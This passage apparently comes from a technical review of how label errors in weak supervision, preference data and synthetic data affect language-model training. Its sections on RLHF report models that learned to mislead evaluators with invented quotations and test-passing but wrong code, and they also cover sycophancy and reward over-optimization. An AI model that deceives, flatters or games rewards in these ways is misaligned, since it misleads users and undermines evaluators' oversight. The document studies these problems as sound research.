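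The table compares the accuracy of student models trained on equal numbers of randomly chosen weak labels, trusted weak labels and correct labels. The maths models were trained with reinforcement learning and the others with supervised fine-tuning.

| Task, supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
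| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition maths, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Selection did nearly as well as correct labels in most of these comparisons, but it fell 13 points short in chess with OLMo2. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the improvement from weak labels as a percentage of the improvement from correct labels, measuring both from the untrained student's performance. Burns and colleagues measure both from the supervisor's performance, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. By Burns and colleagues' measure, the Qwen3 student in the first row had recovered 78% of the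 gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels before any training.

Trusted labels beat official solutions in chess, and the main reason seems to be which puzzles the network selected. When the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the official solutions, the largest Qwen3 student scored 43.6%, still well above the 39.9% from randomly chosen puzzles with official solutions. The selected puzzles were easier on average, but training on random weakly labeled puzzles of matched difficulty did not help the largest students. The official solutions were also imperfect. They differed from fewer than 5% of the selected moves, and where they did, a chess engine often rated the weak model's move as stronger.

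The method needs a labelled dataset in the same format, and it worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also learns from that dataset what counts as correct, so a systematic error in the data would probably carry over into the selection.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) selects labels without known answers for single steps in a model's reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Several automatic labellers label each step. The method sorts the steps by whether the labellers agree on them and whether they agree on the 20 most similar steps. The final training set draws evenly from the resulting four groups, because steps on which all the labellers agree tend to be trivial. Chan and colleagues report competitive results with fewer labelled steps. Like any measure of agreement, the method can miss mistakes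 that the labellers share.

### Label refinement

A developer can use the stronger model to improve weak labels instead of discarding them. In label refinement, the strong model reads some examples with weak labels, writes its own answers to the training questions, and then trains on those answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that label refinement is statistically inconsistent, meaning that some error remains however much data the developer collects.

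One analysis of training a strong model on a weak model's labels assumes that a language model is a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas, and that fine-tuning only changes how often the model uses each one. The weak model's examples help the strong model infer which persona the developer wants, but they usually leave some doubt. If the strong model is 90% sure, about one in ten of its refined answers still comes from the wrong persona. Relabelling a million more questions the same way would not lower that share. Training directly on the weak labels is also statistically inconsistent under these assumptions, because the strong model learns the weak model's errors along with the persona.

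Somerstep and colleagues show that a third procedure would converge on the right answer. It identifies the concepts in each model's output, finds the strong model's concept that best matches the weak labels, and uses the strong model's version of that concept. They tested a simplified form by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona. Training directly on weak labels made its answers less accurate, while refinement preserved accuracy but only partly taught the persona. Grouping the strong model's answers and training on the group closest to the weak labels avoided both problems.

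In Somerstep and colleagues' test on school maths problems, refined labels worked better than raw weak ones, though not as well as answers from a more capable model. The test was small, and they consider the full procedure too idealized for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The proof also depends on the mixture assumption. Inconsistency means some error will remain, but it may be small, particularly when the weak examples make the desired concept obvious.

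## From human preferences to reward models and model behaviour

In preference training, errors in the annotators' comparisons affect the reward model and then the policy, and they can shrink or grow at either step.

### From comparisons to scores

An annotator who compares two responses records only which one is better, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each response. Developers usually bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

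P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

| Reward gap in A's favour | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the response's score. Training adjusts the model to maximise the probability it gives to the annotators' choices. The standard loss for a pair of responses is the negative logarithm of that probability. For example, the loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below.

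Many annotators also record how much better the preferred response is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how developers have adapted a model built for yes-or-no choices to use these ratings. Some require a larger reward gap for "significantly better" than for "slightly better", some give strong preferences more weight, and some treat each rating as a probability, such as 95% for the strongest and 65% for the weakest. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers have to guess these numbers. Their own method learns from the data how large a reward gap corresponds to each rating, and it predicted new ratings to within one level about 85% of the time. Graded ratings can show which comparisons were close, but they offer less protection against bias, because an annotator swayed by a confident tone may well rate the wrong answer "significantly better".

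Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximize

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the KL divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this expression multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, uses this relationship to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods start from the same comparisons, so both can learn the annotators' mistakes.

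### Random flips and shared biases

If a share η of the comparisons is flipped at random, a response that people prefer with probability p wins a share

(1 − η) · p + η · (1 − p)

of the recorded comparisons. With 20% flips, an 80% preference becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The reward gap that fits the data falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but the better response stays ahead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a reward model trained in the ordinary way converges on these distorted probabilities.

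Randomly flipping labels shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, no response can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons, so no gap can exceed 1.39. An answer that 99% of people would reject has a true gap of 4.6, which shrinks to 1.35. Before the flips, this gap is more than three times as large as the gap for an 80% preference. Afterwards, it is less than twice as large. A reward model trained on such data still ranks a dangerous answer below a dull one, but it understates the difference.

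A minority of wrong labels has so much influence because of the shape of the loss. Wang and colleagues point out that training adjusts the model most on pairs where its ranking is furthest from the label, and that these often include mislabelled pairs. When a reward model scores the better response 3 points above the worse one, the gradient from one flipped comparison is about 20 times as large as the gradient from one correct comparison.

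More data helps against random flips. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that a model can rank nearly all new pairs correctly as long as the share of flipped labels stays below

½ − a margin proportional to √(log N / N)

where N is the number of training examples. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 makes the margin almost eight times smaller. The margin also depends on how tightly each of the two kinds of example clusters in the model's internal representation, so subtle preferences need more data. The proof covers a simplified setting with two such clusters, and its main result concerns flips that are equally likely for every example.

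A bias that annotators share, however, can make them prefer the wrong answer. For example, a hesitant correct answer might lead a confident wrong one by 0.5 on accuracy alone. If annotators unknowingly add a bonus of 1 for confidence, the wrong answer leads by 0.5 and wins 62% of comparisons. This bonus reverses the preference only when the correct answer's true lead is less than 1. With a true lead of 2, the correct answer would still win most comparisons, but 73% of them instead of 88%.

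Optimization then magnifies any gap the reward model has learned. In the table below, the starting model gives the hesitant correct answer 90% of the time and the confident wrong one 10%, and β is 0.1.

| Comparisons | Wrong answer wins | Correct answer's learned lead | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 38% | +0.50 | 0.1% |
| 20% flipped at random | 43% | +0.30 | 0.6% |
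| Bonus of 1 for confidence | 62% | −0.50 | 94% |
| Bonus and random flips | 57% | −0.30 | 68% |

The policy now almost always follows what was only a modest preference among annotators. Random flips do little harm on their own, and in the last row they limit the damage because they shrink every reward gap, including the false one. A stronger penalty also limits the damage. With β at 0.5, the biased comparisons would produce only 23% wrong answers, but accurate ones would produce 4% instead of 0.1%.

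The reward model may also apply the bonus to prompts that no annotator saw. If it has learned to score confident answers higher in general, the policy can increase its reward by sounding confident on any subject.

### An experiment on misleading answers

People miss more factual errors when answers are assertive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training teaches a model to exploit such weaknesses when nobody intends it to. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could tell whether a model had improved or had only become more convincing.

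In the first task, the model answered questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. It chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges. Each problem had 34 unit tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

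The researchers started from two models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained them with three different rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments. Those people had worked without a time limit.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from users' votes on Chatbot Arena.
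- For programs, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest unit tests.

The last reward stood in for human judgment because there were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was actually correct (0.49). The 0.59 was nearly as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

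Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, on 250 questions for each dataset. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. The researchers had trained a larger group and dropped people who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

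| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate: before | After | False positive rate: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, they made more mistakes than random guessing would have. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain their rise. Evaluators' error rates on the original model would have badly underestimated how often they would approve the trained model's mistakes.

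Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. The error rate rose for 71% of individual evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% with the programming reward, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also made no less effort after the model's training. They used their full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

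In the most informative control, the researchers trained the same starting models on true correctness, rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Evaluators judged a random subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved this time, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the models learned to mislead because of errors in the rewards, not because of reinforcement learning alone.

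For the reading task, however, the control rewarded the model only for the right choice. This made the reward accurate, but it also meant that the argument no longer counted. After this training, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators answered that they were unsure. The comparison therefore cannot show what would happen if a model were rewarded for arguments that experts had checked. The programming control is cleaner, because every part of a program affects whether it passes the tests. Evaluators of those programs became more confident and better calibrated.

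### How the trained models misled people

Before training, the question-answering model's errors were often noticeable because it invented irrelevant evidence or argued for one option and then the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but in support of its conclusion. For a question about open-access publishing, it invented quotations with precise figures for the economic benefits, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. In other cases it picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even people who checked them against the text.

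After training, errors in the programs were harder for evaluators to find. The programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so people gave up on following the logic and relied on tests. Incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though training had never used those tests. In one case, a clearly structured program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's replacement passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator tried. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

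The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback than the other two. The reward was an automatic check that required programs to pass only the two simplest tests, so the model unsurprisingly learned to pass simple tests and little else. Rewards of that kind have problems whether or not a person reads the program. The general reward for questions is much closer to commercial practice, and it produced nearly the same rise in false positives as the task-specific reward.

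Evaluators had three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage takes around a quarter of an hour to read, so they had to depend on the model's argument. More time might have reduced their errors, but the task-specific reward model, which learned from annotators with no time limit, still led to the largest rise in the evaluators' error rate. The experiment also used small models from 2023, so it doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a current system that can do the task well. Such a system would give fewer wrong answers, though the ones that remain may be harder to spot.

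Inspecting the model's internal activity did not help much either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity. The probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model Wen and colleagues had trained.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined human preference data and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. Their work also provides evidence that such answers can deceive people, though Wen and colleagues note that the human part of the study used a model explicitly instructed to deceive. In Bradley-Terry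 terms, agreement adds a bonus to a response's score, as confidence does, and this bonus can outweigh the advantage of a correct answer that contradicts the user.

The bias is likely to be stronger when users rate their own conversations, because the rater is the person the model has flattered. One example is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its account of the update, the company said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

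OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness, because a model that has learned to please users tends to do well when users choose which version they prefer. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a comparison test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results. This account is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and the company released several changes together, so the account does not establish how much of the effect came from the ratings.

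### Reward over-optimization

A policy over-optimizes a reward when its scores keep rising but its responses stop improving or get worse. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, attribute this to both noisy annotations and shortcuts. A reward model that cannot fully learn what people value relies on features that tend to accompany what they value, such as length or typical phrasing, which the policy can easily produce. Wen and colleagues cite a model that wrote longer, lower-quality answers when trained with a reward learned from votes on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites.

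Even purely random errors inflate the score of the response that is selected. Suppose a program generates 20 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and the scores reflect true quality and random error in equal measure. On average, the winner will score 2.6 units above the mean, with half of that coming from quality and half from random error. Choosing it is still an improvement, but a smaller one than it seems. Improvement isn't guaranteed when the scores reward a shortcut such as length, because the policy can keep making its answers longer after the extra text has stopped being useful.

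Developers can limit over-optimization by stopping training earlier, strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model, or combining several reward models. Combining them takes a lot of computation and, as with panels of judges, helps only where their errors differ. Duan and colleagues say that corrections for one bias, usually length, tend not to carry over to others. Their alternative trains the reward model to build each score from a few non-negative components, in the hope that the components it drops will include the shortcuts. They report that this substantially reduces over-optimization.

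### Noise-tolerant training

Another approach changes the loss so that wrong comparisons do less damage in the first place. Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, uses the estimated share of flipped labels, η:

corrected loss = [(1 − η) × loss with the given label − η × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2η)

If the flip rate η is right and the flips are random, the average of the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. For example, suppose 20% of labels are flipped, and the loss is a with the true label and b with the false one. The corrected loss is (0.8a − 0.2b) / 0.6 for the 80% of labels that are right and (0.8b − 0.2a) / 0.6 for the rest. The b terms cancel in the average, which leaves a.

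A symmetric loss achieves something similar without an estimate of η. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which the values with the given label and with the reversed label always add up to the same constant, K. With random flips, the average loss is then

(1 − η) · loss + η · (K − loss) = (1 − 2η) · loss + η · K

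With a symmetric loss, if the flip rate η is below one half, flipped labels shrink the differences in loss between reward models but do not change which model is best. The ordinary loss lacks this property because it grows without limit as the model's probability for the given label approaches zero. A symmetric loss preserves the ranking of responses but not the size of the gaps between their rewards.

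Wang and colleagues propose a loss that nearly ignores pairs where the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label, and concentrates on pairs where the model scores the two responses about equally. Using it requires knowing only an upper limit on the noise rate. But the theory assumes that one response in each pair is always better, so it treats every minority preference as a mistake, which makes the method better suited to questions of fact than to questions of taste.

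Both groups tested their methods by flipping labels at random in Anthropic's HH dialogue data and training versions of Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's responses. The studies used different judges and comparison responses, so the rates are comparable only within each study.

| Study and method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
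| Wang and colleagues: ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Wang and colleagues: robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Wang and colleagues: their own loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Nishimori and colleagues: ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Nishimori and colleagues: robust DPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% |
| Nishimori and colleagues: symmetric loss | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% |

Robust DPO recovered most of the lost performance for Wang and colleagues but made no difference for Nishimori and colleagues, even though they gave it the true rate of added flips. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, which may have helped. Nishimori and colleagues also had less performance to recover, because 40% flips lowered ordinary DPO's score by only 5 points in their study, compared with 16 in the other. How much a developer gains from a corrected loss seems to depend heavily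 on the rest of the training set-up.

None of the added flips resembled a bias towards confident answers. Nishimori and colleagues' theory assumes that errors do not depend on the item, though they acknowledge that real errors often do. Wang and colleagues show that their loss still works when noise rates vary between items, but only if every item's rate is below one half. When a confident wrong answer wins 62% of comparisons, the rate exceeds that limit, and the loss would strengthen the false preference.

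Labels that someone has checked can supply the missing information. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate separate error rates for each response with the help of a small clean set, amounting to 5% of the training data. Their method scores single responses as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, and works as follows:

1. A small network predicts the annotators' false negative rate, μ, and false positive rate, ν, for each response.
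2. The method converts each label, 1 for good or 0 for bad, into (label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν), an estimate of the true label.
3. It compares the responses and their estimated labels with those in the clean set, and adjusts the network until the two collections match as closely as possible.
4. It trains the reward model with a loss corrected for each response's own error rates.

For a response with μ at 10% and ν at 30%, a label of 1 becomes 1.17 and a label of 0 becomes −0.5. Both values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but the expected value of the corrected label is 1 if the response is good and 0 if it is bad. This is the formula for correcting a judge's pass rate, applied to one response at a time, and it is just as unstable when J is close to zero.

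The researchers tested CleanRM on three datasets with simulated label errors. The error rate varied between responses, depending on another reward model's scores. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the clean labels that each reward model explained. A negative R² means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
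|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a separate rate for each response made a large difference, but the method only slightly outperformed its best competitor. Several competitors did better on mean absolute error. Policies trained with the reward model were also safer. With Qwen3-8B, the score on HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, rose from 0.67 with ordinary training to 0.79.

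For these results, Pan and colleagues treated the datasets' original labels as correct before adding errors. Their clean set therefore includes any mistakes that the original annotators or models shared, and CleanRM would learn to reproduce them. In practice, the method depends on whether the people who check the 5% can avoid the mistakes that other annotators make.

### Model critiques as an aid to labellers

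Developers can also try to make the comparisons more accurate, for instance by having a language model point out possible flaws before a person decides. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that labellers who saw these critiques identified about 50% more flaws in summaries. Wen and colleagues highlight this study because it included subtle, misleading errors, which most tests of such assistance leave out.

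In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticize code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring mistakes. It also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a labeller to reject a correct program. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

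A critique gives the labeller something specific to check, such as a claim that the passage does not support, so tone may affect the verdict less. But if developers train the critic on people's ratings of its critiques, it may learn to write criticism that sounds right even when it is wrong, and a labeller with three minutes will have trouble spotting the errors.

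## How accurate model-generated training data is

Developers also use language models to generate training data, including questions, solutions and preference labels. These models make mistakes, as human annotators do, but they are cheap enough to run that a developer can generate far more examples than needed and discard those that fail a check. The accuracy of the remaining examples depends on the model, the check and the difficulty of the questions.

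### The main kinds of synthetic data

A model can write both the questions and the answers. *MathScale* (2024), an early example in maths, used solutions from GPT-3.5. The questions can be faulty, and if a problem is unsolvable, every solution to it is wrong. *RV-Syn* (2025) compares samples of 1,000 items from several datasets and reports more errors in problems written directly by a model than in those written by humans. *AceMath* (2024) dropped model-written problems of more than 300 words because they were often unsolvable.

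In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a stronger model's solutions to a set of questions. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write 736,712 Python programs for 28,904 competition questions. A model can also train on its own solutions. The developer samples many attempts at each question and keeps those whose final answer matches an answer key.

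Models can generate training data by rewording existing text. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B reword human solutions to maths problems, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, solved 37% of a set of competition problems after training on the reworded solutions, compared with 30% after training on the originals. Despite this improvement, the rewording could still have introduced errors into some solutions.

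Finally, a model can label existing items, for example by choosing the better of two responses. The table shows how often models made mistakes in solutions and labels before any filtering. The figures for the two newest models come from *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026), and the label figures come from Nahum and colleagues.

| Task | Model | Standard | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written maths problems | GPT-3.5 | People checked 100 | 31% |
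| Model-written maths problems | GPT-4 | People checked 100 | 13% |
| Competition programs | DeepSeek-R1 | Unit tests on 445,618 | 66% |
| Competition programs | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Unit tests on 26,641 | 27% |
| Competition programs | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | Unit tests on 26,641 | 35% |
| Labels for text pairs | GPT-4 | Corrected labels for 640 | 17% |

DeepSeek-R1's failure rate is high partly because Ahmad and colleagues asked it for extra solutions to the hard questions. Some of the programs that failed may also have been correct, since unit tests contain mistakes.

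Model-written answers to maths questions also contain more errors when the questions are harder. The annotators for *MathDebugger* (2025) found errors in 20% of 800 answers to simple questions and 37% of 1,200 answers to challenging ones. The researchers deliberately used models of different strengths and left out some items, so these figures are not typical error rates.

A second model often fails on the same questions as the first. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro failed on the same 25% of the programming problems, compared with the 9% or so expected if their failures were independent.

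### What a filter achieves

Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, and a filter has a false negative rate FNR and a false positive rate FPR. The filter keeps a share p(1 − FNR) of all answers that are correct and a share (1 − p) · FPR that are wrong, so the share of kept answers that are correct is

p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p) · FPR]

The table applies this to a filter with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 20%.

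| Correct before filtering | Answers kept | Correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 98% |
| 60% | 62% | 87% |
| 30% | 41% | 66% |
| 10% | 27% | 33% |
| 1% | 21% | 4% |

The same filter that works well on easy questions leaves mostly wrong answers on hard ones. It multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by (1 − FNR) / FPR, which is 4.5 here. If there are nine wrong answers for every correct one before filtering, the filtered set still has two wrong answers for every correct one.

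Youden's J alone is not enough to choose a filter. This filter has a J of 0.7, and so does a stricter one with a false negative rate of 28% and a false positive rate of 2%. The stricter filter multiplies the ratio of correct to incorrect answers by 36, so data that was 10% correct becomes 80% correct. It keeps only 9% of the answers instead of 27%, which is usually acceptable when generating answers takes little compute.

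Developers often combine several checks. *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025) used a program to compare maths answers with reference answers, then a small language model to judge whether the answers were correct and consistent, and required code to pass test cases. If an answer must pass two filters like the one in the table, and their errors are independent, the combined false positive rate is 4% and the combined false negative rate is 19%. Filtering would then turn a dataset that is 10% correct into one that is 69% correct.

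It is a strong assumption that a checker's errors are independent of the generator's, especially when there is no answer key. *AceMath* kept solutions whose final answers matched those of a second model, so any mistake the two models shared passed the check. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model checks its own solutions and may accept a mistake for the same reason it made it. The paper prompts the model to be strict about errors but, when unsure, to "lean toward accepting statements unless they contain clear errors". That probably makes the model reject fewer correct solutions and accept more wrong ones, which is the wrong trade for hard questions. If a developer repeats the cycle of filtering and training, the model can also drift towards the filter's bias, as *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows.

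### Right answers with wrong reasoning

When training data consists of worked solutions, a filter that checks only the final answer can let through bad reasoning. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a student who must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one maths course.

There are nine ways to do this. Three include both maths courses and one other subject. If the student takes only one maths course, they need two of the other three subjects, which gives three ways with algebra and three with geometry. Gemma 2 27B's solution had the student pick only one other subject in these cases, leaving them a course short. But there are also three ways to pick one subject out of three, so the solution still reached nine and passed the filter.

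Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions from a Gemma model and ten from a Qwen model, all with correct answers, and judged four of the Gemma solutions and two of the Qwen solutions to be fundamentally flawed. Twenty solutions are too few for a reliable rate. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports rates for stronger models on 32 questions.

| Model | Correct answers | With flawed reasoning |
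|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 48% |

The researchers chose these questions because another model's reasoning was flawed every time it answered them correctly, so the rates should be lower for ordinary questions.

Flawed reasoning is likely to be more common among correct answers to hard questions. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning in 2% of its attempts, whatever the difficulty. If it reaches the right answer through sound reasoning in 60% of attempts, about 3% of its correct answers have flawed reasoning (2 out of 62). If it does so in only 4% of attempts, 33% of its correct answers have flawed reasoning (2 out of 6).

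Models can also produce flawed reasoning when all their training solutions are valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained small models on artificial school maths problems whose steps a program can check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and the gap between correct answers and valid reasoning widened as problems became harder than those in training. Training a model on its own correct answers would therefore add invalid reasoning to data that had none.

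A solution with a correct answer can still be poor training material if it continues after establishing that answer. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained better student models by cutting off the surplus text.

### Training on wrong or unverified solutions

Training on wrong or unchecked solutions does little harm in some experiments and a great deal in others. The table compares student models' test scores in three studies, including *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025).

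| Study and task | Student | Correct or verified solutions | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues: programming | Qwen2.5 14B | 47.0 | 52.3 (all wrong) |
| Guha and colleagues: maths, code and science | 7B model | 41.9 | 45.0 (unverified) |
| Guha and colleagues: maths, code and science | 32B model | 64.5 | 62.1 (unverified) |
| Chandra and colleagues: school maths | Gemma 2 2B | 38 | 40 (all wrong) |
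| Chandra and colleagues: competition maths | Gemma 2 2B | 23 | 19 (all wrong) |
| Chandra and colleagues: Countdown | Gemma 2 2B | 36 | 16 (all wrong) |

Ahmad and colleagues' two training sets were the same size but covered different questions. The failed programs were for harder questions, and the student seems to have learned more from them than from working solutions to easier questions. Any filter on correctness shifts the data toward easier questions. If a teacher attempts equal numbers of questions that it gets right 60% of the time and questions that it gets right 10% of the time, 86% of the solutions left after a perfect filter would be to the easier questions.

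The school maths result may have the same cause. The wrong solutions came from 594 problems that the 27B model had got wrong at least once, while the correct ones were a random sample, so the wrong set probably contained harder problems. The two-point difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

Filtering also shrinks the dataset. *FLAMES* (2025) reports an average score of 73.0 for a student model trained on 150,000 model-written maths problems, and 71.2 for one trained on the 70,000 that passed a solvability check.

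The filter may also select data poorly. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write unit tests for part of their code data. A student model trained on programs that passed the tests scored 36.0 on a programming benchmark, while one trained on a random sample of the same size scored 38.5. Dropping proof questions, which have no final number to match, lowered the average score of their 7B model from 41.9 to 39.4.

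A solution with a wrong answer can still contain a lot of good reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten such solutions from each of two models and found only minor problems in six of one model's solutions and seven of the other's. They cite earlier work by Havrilla and Iyer, in which models tolerated many isolated errors, such as a single miscalculation, but were very sensitive to logical errors that spoil every later step.

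Chandra and colleagues tested how much error a student model can tolerate in its training data. They had a model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then mixed these with solutions that reached the correct answer and trained Gemma 2 2B on the mixture.

| Thoroughly wrong solutions in the training data | Accuracy on competition maths |
|---|---|
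| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Before training, the model solved 12% of the problems when given no examples in the prompt, so training only on thoroughly wrong solutions made it worse. After training on ordinary wrong solutions, it solved 19%, slightly more than the 17% it solved after training on correct human solutions. Chandra and colleagues think models learn more easily from text that resembles their own output, which would also explain why rewording the human solutions helped.

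Countdown leaves less room for error, because models have to reach a target number using three or four given numbers exactly once each, and one wrong operation ruins the result. Training on wrong solutions still improved the models' performance on this task, but less than half as much as training on correct ones.

A developer can improve correctness without losing the hard questions by replacing wrong solutions instead of deleting them. *X-Coder* (2026) generated about eight candidate solutions for each programming task and ran them against tests. The student model scored 6.4 points higher than when it was trained on unverified solutions, but the checking took about 24 million program runs. In the *MathScale* experiment, replacing the 26% of solutions that GPT-4 judged wrong made little difference, but GPT-4 made mistakes, and the student was an older and weaker model.

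Correct solutions seem to help when filtering does not change the mix of questions, and to matter most in tasks where every step has to be right. Verification helped Guha and colleagues' larger student model and hurt the smaller one, but one comparison at each size is not enough to conclude that larger models need cleaner data.

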